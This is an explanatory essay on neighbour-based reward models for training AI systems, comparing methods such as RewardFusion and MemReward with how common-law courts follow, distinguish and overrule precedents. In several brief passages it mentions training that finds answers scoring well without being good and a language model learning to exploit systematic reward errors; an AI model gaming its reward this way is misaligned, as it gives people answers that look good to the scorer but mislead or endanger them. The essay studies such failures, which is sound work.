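# Judging AI outputs by precedent: neighbour-based reward models and the problem of superficially similar cases

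## Reward models, courts and the use of earlier cases

A reward model is a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the answer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other AI systems to produce high-scoring answers more often than low-scoring ones. An ordinary reward model scores each answer on its own. Some methods also look up similar past answers and use their scores, or people's verdicts on them, to adjust or replace the new score. The result is a neighbour-based reward, where the neighbours are the stored cases most similar to the new one.

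Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States decide disputes partly by looking at how earlier courts decided similar ones. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about when an old decision should control a new one and when the two cases only appear to be alike. Neighbour-based rewards raise the same problem because they also treat a new case according to its resemblance to old ones.

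### From human preferences to a score

Developers usually build and use reward models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model on sample questions and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model further, using the reward model's scores as the signal.

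Each preference is a choice between two answers. Suppose a user asks an AI system how much of a common painkiller to give an adult, and the system writes two answers. One states the standard adult dose, the minimum safe time between doses and the daily maximum. The other advises taking as much as the pain requires. A person reads both and picks the first. The person doesn't have to score either answer out of ten, which people do inconsistently.

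The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to lower the ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ of the score difference is the model's probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. If the careful painkiller answer scores 2.0 and the reckless one 0.5, that probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so training raises the careful answer's score relative to the reckless one's. OpenAI used about 33,000 questions for this step with InstructGPT,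 the 2022 model that later uses of the method followed.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. The constant could even vary from question to question, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. An answer about painkillers and an answer about tax law that both score 2.0 therefore need not be equally good. A method that averages scores across different questions assumes they are comparable, which this training never directly enforces.

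In the third step, the AI system generates answers to a large stock of questions and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make answers more likely if they scored above average and less likely if they scored below it. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and hard enough optimisation finds answers that score well without being good. Training also tends to amplify scoring errors. If the reward model overrates some kind of dangerous answer, training makes that kind of answer more common.

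RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on problems, such as those in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers sometimes prompt a language model to compare two answers and use its verdict instead of a reward model's score. A program cannot check an answer to the painkiller question, so a person or a model still has to judge it.

### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

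A program needs a measure of similarity before it can look up similar cases. The standard measure starts from embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent texts. Texts with related meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show the idea with a toy version that anyone can check by hand. They count how often the words "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a given word in Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets the list (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). The list for "information" is more than twice as long, as an arrow in space, as the list for "digital", because the word is more frequent, but the two arrows point almost the same way. Cosine similarity ignores the length and keeps the direction:

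$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' lengths. The value is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

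Current systems use neural networks to embed whole passages. Each embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. The network first computes a list for each word in its context, so "bank" gets a different list beside "river" than beside "account". It then combines these lists into one for the whole text, often by averaging them.

What counts as similar depends on how developers trained the network. Baidya (2026) notes in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* that a network trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct answer, since the two use different words. Sentences with opposite meanings can also have a high cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grant funding, one in which money "may be available" and the other in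 which it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

Given a similarity measure, the simplest way to judge a new case is to copy its neighbours. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed this method, nearest-neighbour prediction, in 1951. The program stores past cases with their recorded outcomes, finds the few that lie closest to the new case, and takes a majority vote if the outcome is a category or an average if it is a number. It never works out a general rule. (With millions of stored cases, the search itself is usually approximate, and will occasionally miss the closest one.)

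To return to the painkiller example with made-up numbers, suppose someone asks how much a grown man can take, and the AI system gives the standard adult dose. The three nearest stored cases are all questions about adults, with cosine similarities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.91. People marked the answers in the first two as good (1) and the answer in the third, which left out the daily maximum, as bad (0). The vote is two to one for "good", and the average label is 0.67. The verdict seems sensible, and the program reached it without using any pharmacology.

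Suppose a new case matches the first stored case, except that the question says "infant" instead of "adult". If that one-word change barely moves the embedding, the program finds the same three neighbours and returns the same verdict, so it approves an adult dose for an infant.

Real pairs of this kind are easy to find. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, used embeddings to collect pairs of questions that resemble each other but need different answers. In one pair, the first question is about the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second is about those in additive models (red, green and blue). A mistake here would be harmless, but the pair has the same structure as the painkiller questions.

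### What a common-law court does with earlier decisions

A precedent is an earlier decision that a later judge must take into account because a court made it, not only because it was right. Precedents come from cases in which the court had to settle a question of law. Most cases never become precedents because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example from the law of trusts. A trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongfully gives it to a recipient who acts in good faith and does not know of the wrong. The court rules that the recipient must return the property because she received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying for it. The ratio, the part of the decision that binds later courts, is the ruling that those three facts are enough to require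 the property's return. The court's reasoning helps later judges decide how broadly to read that ruling, but on the standard view it does not bind them. Other remarks in the judgment, such as comments on the recipient's honesty, are not binding either.

Suppose all three facts hold again in a later case with a different recipient. The court must either follow the precedent and order the property returned, or distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference in the facts. If this recipient has already used the property as security for a loan, and returning it would leave her worse off than if she had never received it, the court may rule that someone who relied on the gift in this way can keep it. The new ruling is narrower than the old one and leaves the old result standing, since the first recipient had not relied on the gift.

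Overruling is more drastic, because the court holds that the earlier decision was wrong and deprives it of binding force. Only some courts may overrule decisions, and they generally can't overrule a higher court, though even a lower court may distinguish a higher court's decision. A judge who thinks a precedent is mistaken but can neither overrule nor distinguish it has to apply it anyway. This seems strange from the outside, because people deciding for themselves do not normally treat last year's choice as a reason to repeat it once they doubt it.

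An analogy is weaker than a precedent because it never binds a court. A precedent applies when the new case is the same as the old one in all relevant respects, though what makes a respect relevant has long been disputed. When a new case falls outside the ratio of an earlier one but resembles it, a lawyer can still argue that the reasons for the earlier decision extend to the new case. The argument is stronger the closer the resemblance, but a judge who finds those reasons poor can ignore it. According to Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an earlier case without a convincing rationale has no weight as an analogy. Resemblance also depends on the legal issue. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, knives are analogous to guns if the issue is weapons and to teaspoons if the issue is cutlery.

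### The two practices side by side

The parts of a neighbour-based reward line up with the parts of this practice roughly as follows.

| | Neighbour-based reward | Common-law court |
|---|---|---|
| Stored case | A past question with its answer | An earlier case, with its facts and the court's reasoning |
| Recorded outcome | The label or score people gave the answer | The ruling, and which side won |
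| Similarity score | Cosine similarity of two embeddings | A judgment that the new facts fall within the ratio, or lie close to it |
| Binding force | The weight a neighbour gets in the calculation | The duty to follow or distinguish |
| Judge | The reward model, plus the formula that brings in the neighbours | The later court |

This comparison needs testing, and some rows already fit badly. RewardFusion, a method Shen and colleagues proposed, has no recorded outcome. It averages a reward model's score for an answer with the same model's scores for very similar training examples. A court working that way would re-judge the old cases itself and ignore what the earlier judges had decided. The similarity row also fits badly, because cosine similarity is a matter of degree, like the strength of an analogy, while a precedent either covers the new case or does not. In this respect neighbour-based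 rewards look more like reasoning by analogy, except where a method counts only neighbours above a fixed cutoff.

Unlike a court, an embedding search gives no reasons. A court that had approved the adult dose would have said why, presumably that an adult body can safely process that amount, and anyone reading the decision could see that this reason does not apply to an infant. A cosine similarity of 0.97 includes no such explanation. It also does not show how broadly to describe the old case. Lawyers reading a well-known decision about a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer could ask whether it covered drinks, things people consume or manufactured articles in general, and they had the court's reasoning to help them choose. The stored painkiller case might be about adults, this drug or doses of any medicine, and the similarity score would be the same under each description.

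The other difference is that a court must follow precedent as part of its duty to apply the law, while a reward model has no such duty. A neighbour's label is at best evidence about what a good answer looks like, and the developers can reduce its weight to zero without wronging the people who supplied it. Yet in operation, a program that only averages its neighbours is more constrained than a judge, because it has no step at which it could distinguish the adult case when deciding the infant one, as a judge could.

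None of this makes using neighbours a mistake. Two people who ask the same thing in different words should presumably get answers held to the same standard, on the old principle that like cases deserve like treatment, and a reward model that scores each answer alone may not achieve this. In the painkiller example, the same procedure worked well for the grown man but endangered the infant. When does judging by neighbours give principled consistency, and when does it carry errors between cases that are only superficially similar?

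## How a reward is computed from neighbouring cases

Ordinary reward models often give a high score to an answer that belongs to a different question. Shen and colleagues measured this fault before designing RewardFusion to correct it. In their opening example, someone asks what RAM stands for in computing. A standard reward model gives the correct answer, "Random Access Memory", a score of 0.63, but gives "Read-Only Memory", which answers a question about ROM, 0.87.

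### Contrast Instructions

Contrast Instructions is a test made up of such look-alikes. The researchers started from four collections of human preferences, covering translations, news summaries, paraphrases of tweets and questions from the StackExchange websites. Within each collection, they used a neural network called SimCSE to embed the questions, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit keeps the questions similar, and they set the upper limit to exclude questions that mean the same thing. Each test item has two questions, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and the answers people preferred for them, $y_A$ and $y_B$.

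Response consistency holds the question fixed and changes the answer. It is the percentage of items for which

$$r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B)$$

Instruction consistency holds the answer fixed and changes the question. It is the percentage of items for which

$$r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)$$

Random guessing would give 50% on both measures. A reward model based on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters, got 53.6% and 49.4%. Three of the authors, voting by majority on 100 items without looking anything up, got 82.8% and 81.7%. In the later conference version, Shen and colleagues let people use search engines and translation tools, and accuracy rose to about 96% on both measures, so the items have right answers that a careful reader can find. GPT-4 did equally well when asked which pairing people would prefer.

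The same reward model chose the preferred answer 75.6% of the time on ordinary test pairs. A likely reason it did so badly here is that both answers in an ordinary pair respond to the same question. A model can do well on such pairs by learning what good answers look like in general, while making little use of the question. Contrast Instructions instead pairs two good answers, one of which responds to the wrong question. One item matches a news story about a woman who lost her home in a storm with another about a couple's fertility treatment. A human reader would not confuse the two summaries, yet response consistency on the news collection was 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing.

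The result for instruction consistency is less surprising. Training compares only answers to the same question, so it never directly teaches the model to score an answer higher when it is paired with its own question than with a different one. Shen and colleagues expected the lower figure for much the same reason.

Some items are weaker than others. In one, both tweets say that the American football player EJ Manuel will be or has been the first quarterback picked, so either paraphrase would nearly fit either tweet.

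### RewardFusion step by step

RewardFusion leaves the reward model as it is and changes what happens when developers use it. Once the reward model has scored a new answer, the method adds four steps:

1. A program joins the question and the answer into one text and embeds it with SimCSE.
2. The program searches the reward model's training data for question-and-answer texts whose cosine similarity to the new text exceeds 0.95.
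3. The reward model scores every text that the search finds.
4. The program averages all the scores, including the new answer's own, and weights each by its similarity to the new text.

Write $r_0$ for the new answer's own score, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the neighbours' scores and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for their similarities. The fused score is

$$R_{\text{fusion}} = \frac{r_0 + s_1 r_1 + \dots + s_n r_n}{1 + s_1 + \dots + s_n}$$

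The new answer's own score has a weight of 1 because any text has a cosine similarity of 1 to itself.

Suppose the new answer scores 2.0, and the search finds two neighbours. One has a similarity of 0.97 and a score of −1.0, and the other has a similarity of 0.96 and a score of −0.5. The fused score is

$$\frac{2.0 - 0.97 - 0.48}{1 + 0.97 + 0.96} = \frac{0.55}{2.93} \approx 0.19$$

The same calculation makes the new answer's score more accurate if the reward model had overrated that answer, but removes nearly all of a good answer's score if the model had underrated the neighbours or if they differ from the new case in a way that matters.

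The similarity weights have very little effect here. Every neighbour has a similarity between 0.95 and 1, so even the least similar one counts at least 95% as much as a case identical to the new one would. A plain average of the three scores would have been 0.17.

The number of neighbours strongly affects how much the new answer's own score counts. With $n$ neighbours of average similarity $s$, that score gets $1/(1 + ns)$ of the total weight. At an average similarity of 0.95, this is about a third with two neighbours, a tenth with nine and a hundredth with 99. If the search finds no neighbours, the score doesn't change.

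This weighting is odd because the neighbours outweigh the reward model's own score where the training data contains many similar examples, which is probably where that score was already most reliable. An unusual answer, on which the reward model is more likely to be wrong, gets no correction.

Training compares answers to the same question, and RewardFusion can change their order only if they have different neighbours, or the same neighbours at different similarities. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and has the two neighbours above, while another scores 1.0 and has none. The first falls to 0.19 and the second stays at 1.0, so the order reverses. If both answers had the same neighbours at the same similarities, the neighbours would add the same amount to both numerators and the denominators would be equal. The gap between the scores would shrink, in this case to about a third, but the order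 would stay the same.

### What RewardFusion achieved

Shen and colleagues tested RewardFusion together with ConvexDA, a change to the training data. ConvexDA makes five variants of each training example by swapping words in the answers for synonyms. It then replaces the original example with one variant at the edge of the group in embedding space.

In the main results table, a row marked "−ConvexDA" gives the result of the combined approach without ConvexDA, which is RewardFusion alone, as the appendix confirms. The figures below are percentages for the LLaMA-7B reward model, averaged over the four collections. The ordinary test accuracy figures come from the later version.

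| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
| With RewardFusion | 55.6 | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| With ConvexDA | 56.5 | 53.7 | 76.1 |
| With both | 57.3 | 54.1 | 76.2 |
| Fine-tuned on contrast pairs | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |

RewardFusion alone adds 2.0 points of response consistency and 3.8 of instruction consistency. On top of ConvexDA, it adds only 0.8 and 0.4. Most of RewardFusion's gain therefore overlaps with ConvexDA's, although Shen and colleagues call the two methods complementary.

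Shen and colleagues found that RewardFusion added 0.5 to 1.1 points on three other reward models, with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters. They give no margins of error for any of these results. An appendix table also lists ConvexDA's response consistency as 55.6 instead of 56.5, so differences of a point deserve little weight.

The last row of the table shows the result of a more direct remedy. Shen and colleagues trained the reward model on extra examples in the format of Contrast Instructions, which pair the right answer with the answer to a similar-looking question. They call the improvement "unfair" because the model had been trained on the test's format. The result is still informative, because training on pairs that differ in a way that matters worked several times better than averaging the model's scores over pairs that hardly differ. Even with this training, the model still performed well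 below people.

The better evidence for the two methods is agreement with human ratings. Shen and colleagues used two collections in which people had rated several answers to each question, and computed the rank correlation between the reward model's scores and those ratings, where 1 means identical orderings. With both methods in use, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.60 on one collection and from 0.36 to 0.42 on the other. It is unclear how much of this increase came from RewardFusion.

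They also trained chatbots with reinforcement learning to see whether a more consistent reward model produces better answers. On 500 StackExchange questions, people preferred the answer from the chatbot trained with the more consistent model 42.2% of the time and the standard chatbot's answer 31.1%. They also rated its answers as more useful, but hardly more factual. Its reward model was the one fine-tuned on contrast pairs, so the experiment supports the general claim that consistency matters but gives no evidence about training a chatbot with RewardFusion.

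### The threshold and the look-alike band

A similarity threshold of 0.95 determines which cases count as neighbours. Shen and colleagues chose it because it worked best on held-out data. Their appendix gives results for other thresholds. These appear to be for the translation collection, since the values at 1.0 match the standard reward model's values on that collection. No neighbour qualifies at 1.0, so that row gives results without RewardFusion.

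| Similarity threshold | Accuracy on look-alikes (%) | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 52.2 | 73.0 |
| 0.80 | 54.1 | 75.6 |
| 0.85 | 56.2 | 76.8 |
| 0.90 | 57.6 | 77.8 |
| 0.95 | 58.4 | 78.1 |
| 1.00 (no neighbours) | 56.4 | 78.0 |

Below 0.9, using the neighbours lowers scores on both measures. At 0.75, scores fall by about four points on the look-alikes and five on ordinary pairs. The useful range is narrow, and at its best RewardFusion gains 2.0 points on look-alikes and 0.1 on ordinary pairs.

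Shen and colleagues drew their look-alike questions from the similarity band between 0.75 and 0.9, which is below RewardFusion's threshold. RewardFusion avoids most false neighbours of the kind in the test because it excludes cases that far away. This is sensible, but it means the test provides little evidence about false neighbours with a similarity above 0.95.

In the painkiller example, someone asks about an infant and the AI system gives the adult dose. Suppose the reward model correctly gives this answer a low score of −1.0. The training data contains two questions about adults with nearly the same answer, at similarities of 0.97 and 0.96, and those answers score 2.0 and 1.5. The fused score is 0.81, so the averaging has turned a correct negative score for a dangerous answer into a positive one.

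The two similarity figures also measure different things. The band from 0.75 to 0.9 compares questions alone, while the threshold compares questions joined to their answers. Attaching the same long answer to two different questions will usually make the joined texts more alike than the questions were. A pair of questions at 0.88 could therefore pass the threshold once both carry the adult dose, and that is the situation in which the difference between the questions matters most. (What embeddings miss, and why, is a subject of its own.)

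### A method from image recognition

Shen and colleagues took the idea from an image-recognition method that Zhao and Cho (2018) described in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. Zhao and Cho wanted to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong.

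Their program finds the five or ten stored images most similar to the new one. A neural network turns each into a list of numbers describing its features, and the program averages these lists using weights the network has learned. The final classifier receives only this average, so the new image affects the result only by helping to determine which neighbours the program finds and how much each counts. RewardFusion relies less on the neighbours, because it includes the new answer's own score in the average. It is also simpler, because it averages finished scores and uses cosine similarities as weights instead of learning them.

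On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network classified 85.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.3% under the strongest setting of an attack called DeepFool. Zhao and Cho's version with ten neighbours, trained with an additional technique for blending examples, got 80.8% on unaltered images and 71.3% under the same attack, even though the attack targeted the network that finds the neighbours. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, the method reduced accuracy on unaltered images more, from 89.0% to 77.7%.

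The method suits this problem because the alterations do not change what an image shows. A photograph of a fish with invisible noise added is still a photograph of a fish, so it should get the same label as its neighbours. In text, however, a change as small as replacing "adult" with "infant" can reverse the correct verdict on an answer.

Contrast Instructions tests for these small differences that matter, so it is an odd test for a method meant to ignore small differences. Another experiment in the same paper would have been a closer match. In it, Shen and colleagues replaced words with synonyms or altered characters while trying to preserve the meaning, and ordinary reward models became steadily less accurate as these changes accumulated. Averaging over near-duplicates might well help there, but Shen and colleagues ran those attacks on reward models without RewardFusion.

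### Neighbours without recorded outcomes

RewardFusion's neighbours come from the reward model's training data, so people have already chosen between those answers. The formula doesn't use their choices, so if the reward model scores a rejected answer too highly, the inflated score still goes into the average.

Training pushed the reward model towards people's choices on these same examples, so its scores for them are probably more accurate than its scores for new text. The method therefore uses some human judgment indirectly, but it doesn't check whether the reward model's score for a given neighbour matches people's judgment.

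Averaging can cancel errors that vary from case to case, but not an error that all the cases share. If the reward model scores every confident-sounding answer one point too high, and the new answer and its neighbours all sound confident, the fused score is also one point too high. Recorded outcomes could correct this, because the people who supplied them may not have the same bias towards confident-sounding answers.

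### Voting with recorded outcomes

The nearest-neighbour vote uses recorded outcomes directly. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried using this vote to supply rewards for reinforcement learning and compared it with their own more elaborate method.

The language models were trained on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where a program can check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. These checks need labelled questions, which cost money, so only 20% of the questions were treated as labelled. The language model writes eight attempts at each question, each with some reasoning and a final answer. On a labelled question, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. For the other 80%, the reward has to be computed another way.

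The vote here uses the seven labelled questions closest to the unlabelled one. Luo and colleagues describe a search that relies only on the question, so all eight attempts at a question have the same neighbours and receive the same verdict.

This is a serious problem, because the training algorithm learns only from differences between attempts. The algorithm, called GRPO, converts the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_8$ into advantages:

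$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, the numerator and denominator of every advantage are zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question about which attempts were better, whether the vote was right or wrong.

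In one question that Luo and colleagues trace in detail, Erin has made 12 pints of juice and drinks 3 cups a day, and the task is to work out how long it will last. Five of the language model's eight attempts were correct. With true labels, the correct attempts would get an advantage of about 0.8 and the incorrect ones about −1.3. The model had also made eight attempts at each of the seven nearest labelled questions, and only 19 of those 56 were correct. A majority vote would therefore mark all eight attempts at the juice question as wrong, which is true of only three, and every advantage would be zero.

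On held-out questions, a vote among neighbours chosen by question alone matched the true labels 77.5% of the time. Such a vote can reach this accuracy by estimating how hard a question is, since most attempts at an easy question succeed and most attempts at a hard one fail. Its accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its value for training, which depends on telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

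Embedding the answer along with the question, as RewardFusion does, would allow different attempts at the same question to have different neighbours. But those neighbours might not separate good attempts from bad ones, because a correct solution and one with a single wrong digit can be nearly identical as text.

### MemReward

MemReward, Luo and colleagues' method, keeps the search by question but adds a way to tell attempts apart. It stores the labelled cases in a graph, a network of linked items, with separate items for each question, each attempt's reasoning, and each attempt's final answer. The graph links each question to the seven most similar questions and to the reasoning in its own attempts, and links that reasoning to the answers.

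Every item starts with the embedding of its text. A graph neural network then updates each item's embedding twice, each time combining it with those of the linked items. The network learns how much weight to give each link. To estimate the probability that an attempt is correct, the program compares the question's updated embedding with those of the attempt's reasoning and answer. Luo and colleagues train the network on the labelled attempts and then freeze it. During reinforcement learning, the program links each unlabelled question to its seven nearest labelled ones and gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its estimated probability of being correct exceeds one half.

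On the juice question, this procedure judged all eight attempts correctly. It gave the five correct attempts probabilities between 0.58 and 0.77 and the three incorrect ones probabilities below 0.05. Its accuracy across the held-out questions was 83.8%.

MemReward uses recorded outcomes less directly than its name suggests. In the equations that Luo and colleagues give, the items in the graph hold text embeddings but no labels. The recorded outcomes shape the network during training, but afterwards the neighbours supply only context. MemReward therefore resembles a reward model that takes related questions as extra input, whereas the plain vote bases its reward directly on earlier decisions.

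It also has no minimum similarity. The seven nearest questions count however distant they are, and for the juice question their similarities were only 0.56 to 0.61. RewardFusion's threshold would have excluded all of them, although the two methods use different embedding networks, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Using a fixed number of neighbours guarantees that every case has others to be compared with, but some of those may have little to do with it. Luo and colleagues found that neighbouring questions had the same outcome about 80% of the time, so this risk is moderate on this material.

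The experiments used two versions of the Qwen2.5 language model, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average score on ten tests over six training runs.

| Reward for the unlabelled 80% | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (questions discarded) | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| MemReward | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True labels (full supervision) | 70.5 | 79.1 |

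Luo and colleagues report that MemReward reaches 96.6% of the fully supervised score on the smaller model and 97.3% on the larger one. These percentages overstate the method's benefit, because discarding the unlabelled questions already reaches 89.0% and 95.6%. A better measure is how much of the remaining gap to the fully supervised score each method closes. MemReward closes 69% of it on the smaller model and 39% on the larger. The vote closes 23% on the smaller model and 9% on the larger, where its advantage over discarding the questions is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

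Label propagation, an older technique, spreads recorded outcomes along the graph's similarity links with fixed weights. On the larger model it scored 76.0, the same as the vote. Relying on a fixed measure of similarity therefore added almost nothing on this model, and MemReward's extra point came from learning what to take from the neighbours.

Most of these tests have answers that a program can check, unlike the painkiller question. The test closest to ordinary reward modelling used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses. The larger model had to predict which response a person preferred, and again had labels for only 20% of the training questions. It was right 57.3% of the time when trained on only the labelled questions, 59.0% with MemReward and 63.0% with all the labels. MemReward's improvement over using only the labelled questions amounts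 to seven or eight of the 450 test questions.

A further experiment makes the results on the smaller model harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues flipped each of MemReward's predicted rewards with a probability of 50%, so the rewards carried no information about whether an attempt was correct. They left the true labels alone. The average score fell only from 68.1 to 67.1. They interpret this as robustness, and credit the true labels on the other 20% of questions and the comparison within each group of eight.

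But training on those true labels alone gave 62.7. About four fifths of MemReward's gain on this model therefore remained when its predictions were no better than chance, and coin tosses gave a higher score than the neighbour vote. Most of the gain must have come from something other than accurate rewards, but the experiment does not identify what. Accuracy did matter once the rewards were wrong more often than a coin toss would be. Flipping 70% of the predictions lowered the score to 58.1, below the result of discarding the questions.

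These errors were also random, so they affect different attempts independently and partly cancel out over a long training run. Similar questions share neighbours, however, so a misleading neighbour is likely to produce the same mistake on all of them. Luo and colleagues leave such systematic errors, and the possibility that a language model learns to exploit them, to future work.

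## What a precedent binds a later judge to

MemReward and the nearest-neighbour vote use earlier outcomes because those outcomes help predict the right reward. But a common-law judge sometimes has to follow an earlier decision even though she thinks it was wrong. Legal philosophers disagree about what exactly she has to follow, and what a program would need to follow precedent depends on the answer.

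### Evidence and authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority an earlier decision can have. It has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it give later judges good reason to believe it is correct. For example, the earlier judges may have been experts, or had unusually good evidence and plenty of time. It has practical authority if it helps determine what the law is, so that later courts must apply it because the earlier court made it.

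Suppose a later judge thinks the court in the trust case should have let the innocent recipient keep the property. If the decision has only theoretical authority, the judge should consider how likely the earlier court was to be right, and may rule for the next recipient if she is still unconvinced. If it has practical authority, she must order the property returned unless she can distinguish or overrule the decision.

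Common-law courts rely on both kinds. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer, 2009) describes an American appeals judge in the Tenth Circuit who knows little about securities law and so follows the Second Circuit, a court of equal rank that she considers more expert. She has no duty to do this. A federal trial judge in New York City must follow the Second Circuit's rulings, even if he thinks its judges are fools, because his court is below it.

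### Precedents as rules

Joseph Raz, Neil MacCormick, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer have defended the view that precedents lay down rules. On this account, the court in the trust case made a rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust and without paying for it must return it. The court applied the rule to the recipient in front of it, and later courts must apply it to anyone else who meets the three conditions, much as they would apply a statute.

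The best argument for this account is that it explains why lawyers separate the ratio of a decision, which is the rule, from the judge's other remarks. Critics reply that judgments rarely state their ratio, and that even when one does, the exact wording does not bind later courts. This shows only that the rules are vague. Lawyers also have to interpret a statute to find out what law it makes, although they have more settled conventions for doing so.

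Distinguishing is a bigger difficulty. A recipient who has used the property as security for a loan meets all three conditions, yet a later court may let her keep it. If the first decision made a rule, the later court has apparently changed it, and even a low court can distinguish a decision of the highest court in this way. Common lawyers do not usually describe this as changing the law. They think the law already contained distinctions the first court had not mentioned.

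Raz suggested that a court may distinguish only where the earlier court would have done so itself, and Schauer suggested a presumption against distinguishing. According to the encyclopedia, courts observe neither limit in practice. Stevens (2018) notes in *Reasoning by Precedent* that Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin admit their strict rules leave no room for distinguishing and recommend that courts give it up. That makes their account consistent, but also partly a proposal for reforming the common law.

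### Precedents as applications of principles

Stephen Perry and Michael Moore argue that a precedent binds later judges to the justification for the decision, and Ronald Dworkin held a related view. One principle behind the trust decision is that nobody can transfer a greater interest in property than they have. The trustee held the property for someone else's benefit and could not give that benefit away.

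This account explains why judges write at length about their reasons but give little attention to the wording of the ratio. It also makes distinguishing seem natural, because a precedent should not bind a judge in a case where its justification does not apply.

In the loan case, however, the justification does apply to the new facts, because the trustee again had no right to give the property away. The court lets the recipient keep it because her reliance on the gift, which the first court never considered, outweighs the principle. Moore's version deals with this by requiring judges to apply the principles that best fit and justify all the past decisions taken together, which could include a principle that protects people who rely on gifts.

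Every version of the view that justifications are binding also implies that they bind courts wherever they apply, including in cases outside the ratio. Analogies would then be binding too, but courts do not treat them as binding.

### Precedents as decisions on the balance of reasons

Grant Lamond proposed an alternative in 2005. He also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so he is not a neutral judge of the other accounts. In the trust case, the three facts in the ratio favoured the beneficiary, for whom the trustee held the property. The recipient's good faith and the trustee's legal power to transfer the property favoured the recipient. The court found the reasons favouring the beneficiary stronger, and on Lamond's account later courts must treat that conclusion as correct.

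The ratio then lists the reasons that were enough to decide the case, and they will be enough again if other things are equal. A new fact, such as reliance on the gift, may change the balance, but good faith cannot, because the first court already took it into account. This explains why judgments describe so many facts that never appear in the ratio.

The main challenge comes from judges who think the precedent was a mistake. A judge who believes that the reasons favoured the recipient all along might treat any small difference as justifying a different result, such as the new case being about land rather than jewellery. Lamond answers that she must ask whether the difference makes the case against the earlier result stronger than it was on the original facts. If land raises no special considerations here, she has to follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such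 comparisons.

This account may also be closer to the rule account than it looks. Stevens classifies Lamond's view as a rule account whose rules give way easily, and McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that Lamond misdescribes Raz's version of the rule account in important ways.

### How general a ratio is

All three accounts depend on knowing how broadly to describe the facts of the earlier case, and the facts themselves do not determine this. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 decision about the snail in the ginger beer, the House of Lords held the manufacturer liable to the woman who fell ill, although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer could accurately be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use or a thing that could injure people if made carelessly. A tin of contaminated artichokes fits all but the first description, while a defective car fits only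 the last two.

The words "without paying" in the trust case raise the same problem. They could mean that the recipient gave nothing, or less than a reasonable price, or less than the best price the trustee could have got on the open market. A recipient who had paid a token sum would escape on the first reading but not on the other two.

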